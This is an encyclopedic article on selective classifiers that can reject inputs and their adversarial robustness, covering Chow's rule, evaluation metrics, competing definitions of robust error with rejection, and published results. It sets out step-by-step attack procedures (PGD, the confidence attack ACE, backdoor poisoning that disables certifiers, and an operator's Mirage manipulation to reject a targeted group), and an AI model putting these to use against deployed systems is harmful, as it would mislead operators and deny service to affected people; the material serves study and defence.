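# Adversarial robustness of classifiers that can reject inputs

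## Classifiers that can reject an input, and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers return a class for every input, even those they are likely to get wrong. A selective classifier, also called a classifier with a reject option, can return "reject" instead and leave the case to a person or a slower system. This is useful in medicine. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for example, a model for cervical screening classifies the cases where its confidence is highest and defers the rest.

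Someone can often make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing an input very slightly. Adversarial robustness is the ability to resist such changes. A reject option might help, because the classifier could decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes a selective classifier as a predictor m, a confidence score g and a threshold τ. For an input x, the system returns m(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and rejects x otherwise. The rejected inputs make up the abstain region. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for rejecting an input: ambiguity, where it could plausibly belong to several classes, and novelty, where it is unlike the training data.

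With neural networks the usual confidence score comes almost for free. The last layer produces one number zᵢ per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax confidence is the largest of the class probabilities that the softmax function outputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used it to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it remains the standard baseline. The same paper warned that the confidence is misleading when viewed in isolation. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of about 0.67. Multiplying all three by ten leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the confidence above 0.9999.

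### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and a correct answer has a loss of 0. Let p be the probability of the most likely class, given the input. The expected loss is 1 − p for answering with that class and c for rejecting, so the classifier should reject when 1 − p > c, or equivalently when p < 1 − c. If c = 0.1, ten rejections are as bad as one error, and the classifier should answer only when p is at least 0.9. This is Chow's rule (*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, 1970).

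Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, consider two classes and a rejection cost of c = 0.2. The system answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects in between. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. The cost c normally lies between 0 and 0.5. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) point out in *ATRO* that a system with c = 0 can reject everything, while at 0.5 or above a two-class system gains nothing by rejecting, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

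Often nobody can assign a loss to a rejection, for instance when errors harm patients and rejections take up doctors' time. An operator might then fix a maximum error rate and answer as many inputs as possible, or fix the share of inputs to answer and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of rule as Chow's is optimal for both goals. The best system predicts the class with the lowest expected loss and rejects when that loss exceeds a threshold, though it may have to choose at random for inputs exactly at the threshold. The confidence score therefore only has to rank inputs correctly by expected loss and need not be a probability.

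The derivation assumes that the system has the true probabilities, but a trained network has only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the estimates make Chow's rule suboptimal, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

### Measuring a selective classifier

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If the system accepts 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 16 of those wrong, coverage is 0.8 and selective risk is 16/800, or 2%. Dividing the 16 errors by all 1,000 inputs gives 1.6%, which Traub and colleagues call the generalized risk. This is the chance that the system accepts an arbitrary input and gets it wrong.

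Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) shows this curve for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color images in ten classes. Even with softmax confidence, the baseline score, rejecting the 20% of ordinary images with the lowest scores cuts the network's selective risk from about 5% to about 0.5%.

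Two summary numbers recur in the literature. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is inverted. AUROC takes no account of how many wrong answers there are, so a poor classifier with well-ordered scores can beat a good one. AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues proposed, averages the generalized risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. For a classifier with accuracy a it works out as

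AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

The first term counts correct answers that rank below wrong ones. The second comes from the wrong answers themselves, so no ranking can remove it. At 95% accuracy, a random confidence score gives an AUGRC of 2.5%, and a perfect one gives 0.125%. An older measure, AURC, averages selective risk. Traub and colleagues object that it puts too much weight on the errors with the highest confidence. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking on five.

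### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

All of these measures describe performance on inputs that nobody has tampered with. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to an image could alter a network's prediction, and named such images adversarial examples. Other networks also misclassified many of them, including networks trained on different images.

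Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of adversarial examples that needs only a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. An adversary who moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with n, even if the change to each input is tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers, so with ε = 8/255 the sum moves by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size moves the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks have the same weakness because engineers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts.

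Researchers measure robustness against an adversary who can change an input by at most a distance ε, called the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single color value. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 thus lets the adversary change every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. A common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of half the range to a single value, or of a little over 2 steps to each of the 3,072 values. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps would give an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, so robustness figures for the two budgets are not comparable.

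### Finding adversarial examples

There are too many images within the budget to try them all, so attackers search using the network's gradients. They choose a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on the true label. They usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. The gradient of the loss shows which direction to change each color value to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every color value by ε in that direction in a single step, and named this the fast gradient sign method.

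Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set it out for the ℓ∞ distance, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
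4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

If a color value is 120 and the budget is 8, the attack may use any value from 112 to 128. If the value starts at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, five steps of 2 raise it to 127. A sixth step would raise it to 129, so the attack clips it to 128.

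PGD needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but can still attack the network, for example by building an adversarial example on a substitute network and hoping that it also fools the target.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the search may have gone wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss. When the softmax confidence in the true class is very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic and no longer gives the attack a search direction. A network can therefore look robust merely because its logits are large. They proposed AutoAttack,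 which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third white-box attack, and a black-box attack. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

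Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test. That qualification matters for selective classifiers because AutoAttack's standard losses are designed to change the label and do not account for a rejection rule. An adaptive attack is a stricter test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as one that the attacker constructs after the defense is fully specified, limited only by the budget and the agreed level of access. Tramèr and colleagues built adaptive attacks against thirteen published defenses and circumvented all of them, although nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. They concluded that building such attacks cannot be automated.

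### Adversarial training

The defense that has held up best is to train on the attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is training. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data. The attack has to be reasonably strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method at large budgets, the networks learned to handle those perturbations but had no resistance to PGD.

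On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps per training image, their network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Black-box attacks were less effective. Accuracy under seven-step PGD was 50.0% with white-box access, but 64.2% when the attacker computed the perturbations on an independently trained copy.

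Progress since then has been slow. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 98 models for the same dataset and budget from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Their average accuracy is 87.5% on clean images and 53.4% under AutoAttack. The most robust model scores 93.6% and 75.3%, while the best model without adversarial training scores 99.5% on clean images. Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also score only around 90% on images perturbed by AutoAttack, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label. Rejection is arguably the right output for those images. But people can still recognize many images that the best model gets wrong, and a reject option would have to catch these.

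### Why a threshold set on clean data is not enough

Suppose an operator picks the threshold that gave 2% selective risk in the example of 1,000 inputs. That average carries over to the next 1,000 inputs if they come from the same source, but an adversary's inputs don't. The adversary searches near each input for a point where the network is both wrong and confident. Such points are so rare in natural data that a larger clean test set would not contain them.

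Chow's rule fails on adversarial examples because the network's probability estimates are wrong, not because the rule itself is flawed. A photograph of a cat with an imperceptible change is still almost certainly a photograph of a cat, and a system with the true probabilities would accept it and answer correctly. On clean data, errors in the estimates arise by accident and the operator can measure their average effect, but an adversary searches for the inputs that produce the worst errors.

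In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step method to make a CIFAR-10 network misclassify 87% of the images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. Given that average, a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have accepted at least about two-thirds of the errors, even though the attack was not designed to raise confidence. (Their budget was on a different scale from 8/255, so the error rate is not comparable with the later figures.) On handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the remaining errors still had an average confidence of 81.4%.

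Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared a range of current adversarial training methods as selective classifiers and found that several raise accuracy under attack but worsen the confidence ranking, which can make the rejection rule less useful. An adversary can also attack the confidence scores without changing the label, as Galil and El-Yaniv did. Pushing correct answers below the threshold causes a forced rejection, which counts as a failure under some definitions of robust error with rejection but not under others.

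## What counts as an error when rejection is allowed

A selective classifier under attack can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or reject the input. The first outcome is a success and the second is a failure, but researchers disagree about how to count rejections. The same system can look robust or almost useless depending on that choice.

### The definitions

Let f(x) be the system's output, which is either a label or "reject", and let y be the true label. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Standard robust error counts an input as a failure if any perturbation within the budget makes the system return something other than the true label:

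standard robust error = average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

A rejection counts as an error here, so a reject option can never improve the score, because replacing every rejection with a guess would lower the error or leave it the same.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defined a more lenient score, the robust error with rejection, under the name "robust risk with detection". An input is a failure if the system does not answer the clean version correctly, or if some perturbation within the budget leads to an accepted error:

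robust error with rejection = average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x + δ) ∉ {y, reject}} ]

Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, the same as misclassifying it, but rejecting a perturbed input does not, however small the perturbation. Counting rejected clean inputs as errors rules out defenses that reject everything.

A third score, the confidence-thresholded robust error, comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. It is the number of inputs that an adversary can turn into an accepted error, divided by the number that have any accepted version within the budget, counting the clean input as a version. An input that the system rejects in every version drops out of the calculation, so a system could improve its score by rejecting more. To limit this, Stutz and colleagues set the threshold in advance, on clean data alone,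 so that the system rejects at most 1% of the clean inputs it classifies correctly. They consider a much larger loss of correct answers unacceptable, so they do not report AUROC, which also reflects thresholds that would reject far more.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, put a price on rejection. Their total robust loss charges 1 for an accepted error, 0 for a correct answer and ℓ(r) for rejecting a perturbation of size r. The adversary picks the perturbation with the highest charge, and the loss is the average over all inputs. They consider two kinds of cost:

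- The step cost is 1 for perturbations up to a cut-off α₀ε and 0 beyond it.
- The ramp cost is ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls from 1 for a clean input to 0 at the edge of the budget. With t = 1 it falls in a straight line.

Both costs fall as the perturbation grows, because a system should be able to classify a slightly changed input, but rejection may be the best response to a large change.

### Five inputs, five scores

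Suppose a test set contains five inputs. In the table, "rejects from 0.1ε on" means that the system answers correctly under every perturbation smaller than 0.1ε, but an adversary can force a rejection with one of size 0.1ε.

| Input | What the system does | Standard robust error | Robust error with rejection | Step cost up to 0.5ε | Linear ramp cost | Confidence-thresholded robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
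| A | Always answers correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Rejects from 0.1ε on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | Rejects from 0.6ε on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | Accepts an error from 0.8ε on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | Always rejects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | left out |
| Score | | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0.66 | 1/4 |

The standard score counts three rejected inputs as errors alongside one accepted error. If wrong answers are dangerous and rejections are only a nuisance, 4/5 is far too pessimistic. The robust error with rejection is too optimistic because it counts B the same as A, although an adversary needs only a tenth of the budget to make the system reject B.

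The ratio would be 1/4 even without E. If the system also rejected every version of D, the ratio would fall to 0/3, although the system would answer one fewer clean input. The 1% rule limits how many correctly classified inputs this can happen to. It does not limit how many perturbed inputs the system rejects, so B still looks as good as A.

With a step cost, the result is 2/5 if the cut-off is below 0.1ε and 4/5 if it is 0.6ε or more. The ramp avoids this jump but can give different failures the same score. A system would also score 0.66 if it accepted errors on 66% of inputs and answered the rest perfectly, or if it never accepted an error but an adversary could force it to reject every input at 0.34ε.

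### The robustness curve

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a robustness curve, which plots 1 − s(α) for α between 0 and 1. Here s(α) is the share of inputs for which the system either rejects at least one perturbation of size up to αε or accepts and misclassifies one of size up to ε. At α = 0, s(α) is the robust error with rejection, and at α = 1 it is the standard robust error.

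In the example, s starts at 2/5, rises to 3/5 at α = 0.1 when B fails, and reaches 4/5 at α = 0.6 when C fails. D counts as a failure throughout, because an accepted error is a failure at any size within the budget.

Anyone who has the curve can work out the total robust loss for their own costs. For any cost that never rises with the size of the perturbation and falls from 1 at zero to 0 at ε,

total robust loss = −∫ s(α) dℓ(αε), with α running from 0 to 1

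This is a weighted average of the curve, with the most weight where the cost falls fastest. A step cost falls all at once at α₀, so the loss is s(α₀). A linear ramp falls evenly, so the loss is the area under s, which here is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.66. With t = 2, the ramp puts more weight on small perturbations, so the loss is 0.594.

Measuring a point on the curve requires two attacks. One searches for a rejected input within αε, and the other searches for an input within ε that the classifier accepts but misclassifies. Either attack can fail to find such an input when one exists, so the measured error is a lower bound on the true error.

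The penalty for rejection can change which system scores better. Chen and colleagues tested several systems on the MNIST handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. When only clean rejections were penalized, a system that rejects inputs near the decision boundary had a loss of 0.039, compared with 0.060 for an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold. Under a ramp penalty with t = 2, the first system's loss was 0.133 and the second's was 0.075. The first system accepted fewer errors but rejected more of the large perturbations.

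A rejection cost that depends only on the size of the perturbation is still a crude model, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It does not account for some traffic signs mattering more than others. It also measures how reasonable it was to expect an answer rather than the harm of not getting one. A car that cannot read a sign is in the same position whether the adversary used 10% or 90% of the perturbation budget.

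### Selective risk at a fixed coverage

Selective risk and coverage also apply to attacked inputs. Sournac and colleagues state the goal of robust selective classification as minimizing selective risk under attack while keeping coverage under attack above a target. This goal suits an operator who has to answer a certain share of inputs.

The result depends on the adversary's goal, because each input now appears in only one perturbed version. Suppose an adversary attacks the five inputs, looking only for accepted errors and leaving an input unchanged if there are none. The system accepts A, B, C and D and misclassifies D, so coverage is 4/5 and selective risk is 1/4. If the adversary also forces rejections wherever possible, the same system with the same threshold accepts only A and D, so coverage falls to 2/5 and selective risk rises to 1/2.

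Fixing the coverage under attack also requires choosing the threshold on attacked inputs, which an operator doesn't normally have in advance. The resulting figures measure how well the confidence score ranks attacked inputs, and a threshold set on clean data may do worse. Sournac and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack and found that, even with a threshold chosen this way, models from three strong adversarial training methods could accept only 18% to 26% of the images while keeping the selective risk at 5%. An adaptive attack could reduce coverage further.

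### Should rejecting a perturbed input be free?

A system could classify clean images as well as an ordinary network does but reject any altered image. Its robust error with rejection would equal its error on clean images, which might be very low, yet an adversary could stop it from answering by changing a single pixel by one step. Tramèr's condition on clean inputs does not exclude such a system.

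Chen and colleagues found a real network that came close to this. It was a network that Stutz and colleagues' method had trained to become less confident as a perturbation grows. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it rejected only 1.82% of clean images, and its robust error with rejection was 24.5%. But for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected some perturbation no larger than 0.02, or about 5 steps out of 255. Once rejections up to that size had a cost, its total robust loss rose from 0.245 to 0.994. (Stutz and colleagues had reported an error of 11.9% at the same budget. Their different definition explains little of the gap, since the system rejects so few clean images. Chen and colleagues used stronger attacks.)

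The finding concerns the worst perturbation of that size, so it does not imply that ordinary noise would trigger a rejection. Not counting rejections as errors mainly improves the scores of systems that reject inputs after small perturbations. It made little difference for an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, that network's loss rose only from 0.500 to 0.501 when rejections of inputs perturbed by up to 5% of the budget were counted as errors.

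Whether the MNIST network produced by Stutz and colleagues' method was useless depends on the application. At the budget of 0.4, the four other existing methods in the comparison had a loss of 1.000 even when rejections were not penalized. The network was much better than those four if an accepted error is a disaster and a rejection is harmless, but hardly better if every rejection counts as a full error.

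Rejection does little harm when the person who perturbs the input is also the one who wants an answer. If someone alters a malicious program to get it past a filter, or a forged check to get it past a scanner, a rejection thwarts the attacker and the defender only has to take a second look. Rejection is more harmful when the adversary tampers with an input that someone else needs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a perturbed speed limit sign and then needs a human to adjust the speed.

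The total robust loss can also include a fixed penalty c for every rejection, clean or perturbed, as in Chow's rule. In the example, D then adds 1 to the total and B, C and E add c each, so the average loss is 0.2 + 0.6c. Rejecting all five inputs would give an average loss of c. If the adversary attacks every input, the system is therefore worth using only when c is above 0.5. Lowering c reduces the loss under attack, but it reduces the loss from rejecting everything by more. With c = 0.2, the system loses 0.32 per input under attack, and the operator would do better to send everything to the fallback. Without attacks it loses only 0.04 per input, so it is still worth using if the adversary reaches fewer than about 57% of inputs.

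### Forced rejection by outsiders

Even when one rejection does little harm, thousands may do a lot. A hospital that expects to review 5% of its scans by hand cannot review all of them. An adversary can therefore mount a denial-of-service attack by forcing more rejections than the reviewers can handle, without causing any wrong answers.

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies this threat for systems that use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget would change the prediction. If the proof fails, the system rejects the input and turns to a fallback. The attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular pattern in the input, either by supplying the trained network or by adding a few malicious examples to the training data. The network passes its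 tests when the pattern is absent, but when the pattern appears, the certifier can no longer prove most predictions robust.

Poisoning 1% of the training data cut the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. Lorenz and colleagues adapted existing backdoor defenses to the new attack, but they had little or no effect. The certifier never issued a false proof. The attack worked because the system's safe response to a failed proof was to reject the input.

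They argue that the damage depends on the fallback. A spam filter and a system that detects obstacles for a moving car need very different fallbacks. Time and money are limited in almost every application, so a fallback that suddenly has to handle most inputs will either give worse answers or leave some inputs unanswered.

### Operators who manipulate rejection

The operator can also be the dishonest party, in which case nobody has to perturb an input. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a lender that wants to avoid lending to a certain group. Openly turning these people down could attract regulators, so the lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for them, then uses that uncertainty as an excuse to put them through a slow and demanding review.

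The Mirage method trains the network normally on everyone outside the chosen group. For members of the group, the training target is nearly uniform, with a small bias b toward the correct class. With K classes, the correct one gets a probability of b + (1 − b)/K and each of the others gets (1 − b)/K. If there are two classes and b = 0.2, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The network still predicts the right class, but with a confidence of about 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject almost the whole group.

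Rabanser and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts loan repayment. They targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvement, about 2.2% of the data. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the manipulation and 91.8% after it, and accuracy within the group hardly changed, so auditing accuracy would not reveal the manipulation. Robust error with rejection would not reveal much either, because it is an average over all inputs, and rejecting the entire group would raise it by at most 2.2 percentage points.

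The manipulation measurably worsens the network's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. A network that is right about 94% of the time on a group but reports a confidence of 0.6 is badly underconfident. An auditor can detect this by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. On the loan data, the average gap rose from 0.009 to 0.029, and in the bin that Mirage targeted it was 0.11.

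A dishonest operator could also give the auditor false confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic protocol called a zero-knowledge proof. It lets the operator prove, without revealing the model's weights, that the scores came from the model it committed to and that the gap in every bin is below a public limit. The proof took 0.42 seconds per person on the loan data, but 333 seconds per image for a larger network that estimates age from photographs of faces, or almost four days for 1,000 faces.

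The audit works only if the auditor's data include enough members of the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. Networks can be poorly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit does not prove bad intent. A system can also pass the audit and still reject the wrong inputs. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot correct a confidence score that ranks inputs in the wrong order.

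## Attacks that get a wrong answer accepted

A wrong answer needs high confidence to get past a threshold. An adversary can perturb a correctly classified input until its predicted label becomes wrong, then continue until the confidence in that label exceeds the threshold. The adversary can also leave every predicted label unchanged and alter only the confidence, raising it on wrong answers and lowering it on correct ones, so that the system accepts the wrong answers and rejects the correct ones.

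### Maximizing confidence in a wrong class

The usual form of PGD maximizes cross-entropy, which amounts to making the confidence in the true class as low as possible, wherever the lost confidence goes. Stutz and colleagues used a different objective against systems with a threshold. If pₖ(x) is the softmax confidence in class k and y is the true class, the adversary looks for

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ max over k ≠ y of pₖ(x + δ) ]

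This is the highest confidence that any wrong class can reach within the budget.

With two classes, maximizing cross-entropy is equivalent to maximizing the confidence in the wrong class, because the confidences sum to one. With more classes, the two objectives can lead to different perturbations. Suppose one perturbation of an airplane photograph gives confidences of 0.02 for airplane, 0.50 for bird and 0.48 for ship, while another gives 0.06, 0.93 and 0.01. The first is better by the ordinary attack's objective, because its cross-entropy is higher (3.9 compared with 2.8), but a system with a threshold of 0.9 rejects it and accepts the second. Attacks that stop as soon as the label changes are even less suitable, because they end right next to the decision boundary, where the top two classes have almost the same confidence.

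An attack's budget can also be too small to push an input past the abstain region. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) describes attacks on a network that looks for mitoses, or dividing cells, in medical images. Of 205 attacks on images without a mitosis, 173 raised the network's score above 0.5, changing the answer, but none raised it above 0.95. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would therefore have rejected all 173. Attacks that tried to hide a mitosis were more successful. Of 3,749 attempts, 3,407 pushed the score below 0.5, and 895 pushed it below 0.05. Those 895 wrong answers would have been accepted at the same threshold, since a score below 0.05 means more than 0.95 confidence that there is no mitosis.

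Stutz and colleagues maximized their objective with a modified PGD that takes a step only if it raises the confidence in a wrong class, and otherwise reduces the step size. They ran it for 1,000 steps from each of ten random starting points and from the unperturbed image, and combined it with six other attacks. For each image, they kept the most confident wrong answer from any run. On photographs of house numbers, the best single run against their defended network gave a confidence-thresholded robust error of 23.6%, but combining all 84 runs gave 39.1%. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes a tool for combining attacks, recommends a similar approach. An attacker who knows the threshold should prefer the more confident of two misclassified versions of an image, and spend any remaining computation on images whose wrong answers are below the threshold.

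Networks without adversarial training have almost no resistance to this kind of attack. Stutz and colleagues set thresholds by their 1% rule and measured an error of 100% for such a network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03 (slightly under 8/255), and 99.9% on the house numbers. For other rejection rules, the attacker needs a different objective. If a system checks whether nearby inputs get the same label, for instance, the attacker has to fool that check too.

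### Why rejected inputs are easy targets

A linear classifier shows how the starting point affects the attack. Suppose it has two classes and a single logit z, and its confidence in the positive class is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The system accepts an answer if its confidence is at least 0.9, so it answers "positive" when z is at least 2.197 and "negative" when z is at most −2.197, and it rejects inputs with z in between.

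If the absolute values of the weights sum to 100, an adversary with a budget of 8/255 can move the logit by up to 100 × 8/255, or about 3.14. The true class of all three inputs below is positive.

| Clean logit | Clean outcome | Logit after an attack of 8/255 | Outcome under attack | Budget needed for an accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Right, accepted | −0.64 | Wrong, rejected | 12.0/255 |
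| 0.5 | Right, rejected | −2.64 | Wrong, accepted | 6.9/255 |
| −0.5 | Wrong, rejected | −3.64 | Wrong, accepted | 4.3/255 |

The attack changes the label of the first input, but the wrong answer has only 65% confidence. To get it accepted, the adversary has to push the logit across the whole abstain region, which takes a perturbation of at least 11.2/255 for any input that starts with an accepted correct answer. The other two inputs start inside that region. The network already misclassifies the third, so the adversary only needs to make the network more confident.

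The threshold therefore protects the inputs the network was sure about, but the inputs the operator meant to send to a person are the easiest to turn into accepted errors. Selective risk rises when this happens. Robust error with rejection does not, because it already counts the second and third inputs as failures when they are clean.

The protection also depends on the scale of the logits. If all weights and logits were ten times larger, the first input would start at 25 and end at −6.4, which is wrong with 99.8% confidence. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the classifier would accept this wrong answer. A threshold chosen to accept a certain share of clean inputs would be higher for the larger logits, which would undo the effect of the rescaling.

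### ACE: changing the ranking without changing a label

Galil and El-Yaniv designed an attack that keeps the network's accuracy exactly as it was. They call it ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted label.
2. If the prediction is correct, change every color value by ε in the direction that lowers this confidence. If the prediction is wrong, change every value by ε in the direction that raises it.
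3. Keep the result if the predicted label is still the same.
4. Otherwise halve ε and try again, up to 15 times, and leave the image alone if nothing works.

In the linear example, ACE would first move the input at 2.5 by the full 3.14. That would change the label, so ACE would try again with half the budget. The logit would end at 0.93, where the label is still right but its confidence has fallen from 92% to 72%. The input at −0.5, which was already misclassified, would move to −3.64, and the confidence of its wrong label would rise from 62% to 97%.

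The white-box version uses the target network's own gradient. The black-box version takes the gradient from an ensemble of ten other networks and uses only the predicted labels from the target. Galil and El-Yaniv tested both on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives AURC, the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. Budgets are on the scale from 0 to 1, so 0.005 is about 1.3 color steps out of 255 and 0.05 is about 13.

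| Network and confidence score | No attack | White-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, softmax | 7.0% | 55.5% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0, softmax | 6.9% | 55.3% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| DenseNet161, softmax | 6.7% | 52.2% | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 9.0% | 62.5% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| VGG16, softmax | 8.1% | 57.2% | 20.8% | 29.8% |
| Five ResNet50s, averaged | 6.4% | 52.3% | 27.9% | 38.1% |
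| MobileNetV2, MC dropout | 9.5% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| VGG16, MC dropout | 8.6% | 50.3% | 18.9% | 26.1% |

EfficientNet misclassifies 22.3% of the images. If every wrong answer had a higher confidence than every right one, its AURC would be 55.8%, so the white-box attack inverted the ranking almost completely. If an operator had accepted only the 20% most confident predictions, almost 100% of them would have been wrong. The AURC fits only this figure, although Galil and El-Yaniv write in their introduction that about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong. AURC makes the damage look larger because it gives the most weight to errors at the top of the ranking, which is where ACE moves them. At this accuracy, a complete inversion would give an AUGRC of 19.8%, compared with 11.2% for a random ranking and 2.5% for a perfect one.

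The black-box attack did the most damage to ResNet50, probably because the ten substitute networks were also ResNet50s. Against an ensemble of five ResNet50s at a budget of 0.005, the attack produced an AURC of 27.9% with ResNet50 substitutes and 18.2% with substitutes of other architectures. When VGG16 accepted more than 60% of the images, the black-box attack caused a higher selective risk at a budget of 0.005 than at 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that ACE, which takes only one step, may overshoot when that step is large.

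Much smaller changes also worked with white-box access. At a budget of 0.0005, about an eighth of a color step, EfficientNet's AURC still rose to 29.2%. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps and would round such a change away, so the attacker would have to alter the network's input directly.

### More elaborate confidence scores

The last three rows of the table cover methods that are supposed to give better confidence scores than a single softmax output. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs one network many times with randomly chosen units switched off, averages the predictions, and measures how spread out the average is.

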